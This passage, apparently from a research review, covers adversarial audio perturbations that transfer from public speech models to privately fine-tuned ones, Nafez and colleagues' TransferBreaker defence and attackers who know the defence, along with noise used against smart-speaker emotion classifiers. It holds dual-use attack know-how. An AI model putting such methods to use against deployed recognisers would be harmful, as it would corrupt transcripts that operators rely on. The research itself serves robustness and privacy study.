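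Researchers who try to hide a speaker's identity already assume that attackers will retrain their models. *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019) compared attackers who don't know about the protection with attackers who know the whole algorithm, and warned against relying on a secret design. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) considers the most realistic attacker to be one who runs the public anonymisation tool on other speech and retrains a speaker model on the output. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) took such an attacker as its starting point and invited researchers to build stronger ones. Even tests with a retrained attacker can overstate the protection. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) warns that high equal error rates may only mean that the attacker's model generalises poorly.

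In the anonymisation literature, the "attacker" is whoever wants the private information, which for a smart speaker is the company. Anonymisation methods change the whole voice instead of adding tones, but anyone who can run either kind of method can also use it to produce labelled training examples. The ESRs of Testa and colleagues therefore apply only to a company that does not retrain its classifier.

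If the company did retrain, the household could train its surrogate on random tones too and evolve a new noise. The best evidence on how this contest might go comes from speech recognition.

### Weaknesses inherited from a public model

Many organisations take a public speech recogniser, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues tested whether keeping the new weights secret protects the model. They fine-tuned four public models (two versions of Whisper, the multilingual XLSR, and MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages) on about 30 hours of speech in each of three languages: Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

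The earlier figures come from this setting, where perturbations made on the public models, at an SNR of at least 27 decibels, raised the private models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. Some of the wrong transcripts looked normal. Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching, so an operator could not have spotted the error from the text alone.

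More fine-tuning hardly improved robustness. Nafez and colleagues trained two of the models on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the WER on clean speech kept improving, but the WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points and remained at about 82%, probably because fine-tuning starts from the public weights and leaves many of the model's sensitive directions in place. A model whose weights are secret can therefore keep the weaknesses of the public model it was fine-tuned from.

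### How TransferBreaker changes the training

Nafez and colleagues' defence, TransferBreaker, adds three components to fine-tuning.

The first defence is adversarial training with perturbations computed on the unchanged public model. Standard adversarial training computes them on the model being trained, which, to first order, penalises the full length of that model's gradient, ‖g‖. Using the public model's perturbations penalises only the slope along the public model's gradient, ‖g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the target's gradient has length 2 and a cosine of 0.8 with the public model's gradient, the slope is 1.6. Training can reduce the slope to 0.2 by turning the target's gradient until the cosine is 0.1, without shortening it. This constrains the model less than standard adversarial training does, but an attacker with a surrogate that matches the new direction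 would face a target as sensitive as before.

The second component acts on the features inside the network. Write h_t for the target's encoder features, h_b for those of the public model and d for the number of features. The penalty is

(1/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖².

The penalty is small if the target's features for a perturbed clip stay close to the public model's features for the clean clip. The public model does not change during training, so the target cannot lower the penalty just by producing similar features for every clip. Using the target's own clean features as the reference, with a safeguard against that shortcut, worked less well, with a WER under attack of 26.6% instead of 24.2% for Whisper medium in Polish.

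The third component uses perturbations that work on both models. Each takes ten steps, and the target's share of the combined gradient grows from 5% in the first step to 50% in the last. Nafez and colleagues intend these perturbations to resemble those of an attacker whose surrogate is closer to the target than the public model is.

At each training step, the program randomly picks either a public-model perturbation or a combined one. It then minimises the sum of the loss on the clean clip, 4 times the loss on the perturbed clip, and 2.5 times the feature penalty. The training perturbations have an SNR of 22 decibels, so they are 5 decibels louder than those in the main tests.

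With TransferBreaker, the average WER under attack was 27.8%, compared with 42.8% after standard adversarial training. On clean speech, TransferBreaker raised the WER from 16.4% to 18.9%, which is one more wrong word in every 40, while standard adversarial training raised it to 20.3%. In noisy surroundings, TransferBreaker may not raise the WER. With background chatter 15 decibels below the speech, the defended XLSR model had a WER of 20.7% in Polish and the ordinary one 22.6%, although for Whisper medium the ordinary model was still slightly better. Training with TransferBreaker took 12 to 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Nafez and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

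### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about TransferBreaker can apply it to the same public model and use the result as a surrogate. Nafez and colleagues gave this attacker audiobook recordings, whereas the targets were trained on recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The table shows WERs averaged over Polish and Portuguese for Whisper medium, XLSR and MMS.

| Training of the target | Clean speech | Attack from the public model | Attack from an informed surrogate |
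|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.9% | 91.4% | not reported |
| Standard adversarial training | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Public-model perturbations only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| The same, with the feature penalty | 15.2% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| Public-model and combined perturbations | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| All three components | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Training only on perturbations from the public model, with the feature penalty, gave the best protection against attacks from that model. The WER was more than twice as high against an informed attacker. This would be expected if the training mostly changed the gradient's direction, so that it differed from the public model's, without much reducing its magnitude.

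The combined perturbations closed much of this gap but gave somewhat less protection against the simpler attack. Even then, the full method was only 1.9 percentage points better than standard adversarial training against informed attackers. Most of its advantage is against attackers who use the public model as it is.

The experiments also give an idea of how much protection comes from hiding the defence, the training data and the final weights. For Whisper medium and XLSR in the same two languages, the defended models had an average WER of 17% on clean speech and 26% under attacks made with the public model. An attacker who also knew the defence raised the WER under attack by about 19 points, to 45%. Giving that attacker the target's training data, so that only the random seed differed, raised it by another 4 points, to 49%, and full access to the target raised it by another 9, to 58%.

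Improving the attack method made less difference than improving the attacker's knowledge. Combining six training checkpoints of the informed surrogate raised the WER in Polish by only about 2 points over a single surrogate.

### Shared weights and shared training methods

In all these experiments, the surrogate and the target were derived from the same public model. Nafez and colleagues did not report whether perturbations made on Whisper mislead MMS, or whether their training method protects a model against perturbations made on a surrogate from another family. The rise to 92.6% is therefore weak evidence about unrelated models. Olivier and Raj's untargeted attacks did far less damage when transferred between such models.

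The label-free attack of Wu and colleagues shows the difference more directly, because they used the same method on related and unrelated models. Against a recogniser built on HuBERT, perturbations made on HuBERT gave a WER of 26.8%, while those made on wav2vec 2.0 gave 1.9%. When the task was to identify individual speech sounds, the error rates were 18.7% and 2.2%. The earlier results for this attack showed that emotion recognition depended less on the shared front end.

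An emotion classifier that uses a public self-supervised model without changing its weights may be even more exposed than a fine-tuned recogniser, since most of the network is then available to anyone. An attacker still needs the right public model and, without contact with the classifier, has to guess which one it uses. If the guess is wrong, the two public models may still share a training method. Olivier and colleagues found that this can be enough for strong transfer between recognisers, although it is a weaker connection than shared weights.

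TransferBreaker's first component requires the operator to know which public model the attacker will use. The operator of a fine-tuned recogniser can make a reasonable guess. Testa and colleagues' surrogate, however, was a small MFCC network, and none of the targets was derived from it. An operator defending against their noise would have no obvious model for generating the training perturbations, so training on the published family of noises seems more promising.

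### Unusual features

An operator might instead choose features that few surrogates use. The waveform model in synthetic-speech detection resisted attacks, but its features may not have been the reason, because it also resisted perturbations from other waveform models.

Unusual features protect the target only as long as the attacker's surrogate doesn't use them too. The product h_tᵀ J_t J_sᵀ h_s measures how a step along the surrogate's gradient changes the target's loss. An unusual front end in the target changes J_t, but an attacker who guesses that front end can build it into the surrogate and change J_s to match. Few front ends are in common use, so an attacker who cannot guess the target's could combine surrogates with different ones, as QFA2SR does.

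Training the target on perturbations from public models gave it an unfamiliar gradient, but attackers recovered much of their success by training a surrogate in the same way. Unusual features might likewise lose much of their protection if the attacker's surrogate uses them too, but nobody seems to have tested this properly. A proper test would need a target with an unusual front end and two surrogates, one with common features and one with the target's. Both surrogates would be trained on the same data, separate from the target's. If perturbations from the second surrogate transferred much better, the unusual features would have protected the target mainly because attackers didn't know them.

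Some features could weaken a noise even when they aren't secret, because they discard it. A front end might estimate the steady power in each mel band from pauses in the speech and subtract it. In the earlier example, a loud tone added 0.0008 to the power of both the calm and the irritated voice in one band. Subtracting that power would restore the original 6-decibel difference, at least on average over many frames, because the voice and the tone partly reinforce or cancel each other in any single frame.

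The household could respond by varying the strength of its tones, which would make them harder for such a front end to remove. But it would first have to discover that the classifier had changed, and a household that never queries the target gets no sign that its noise has stopped working.
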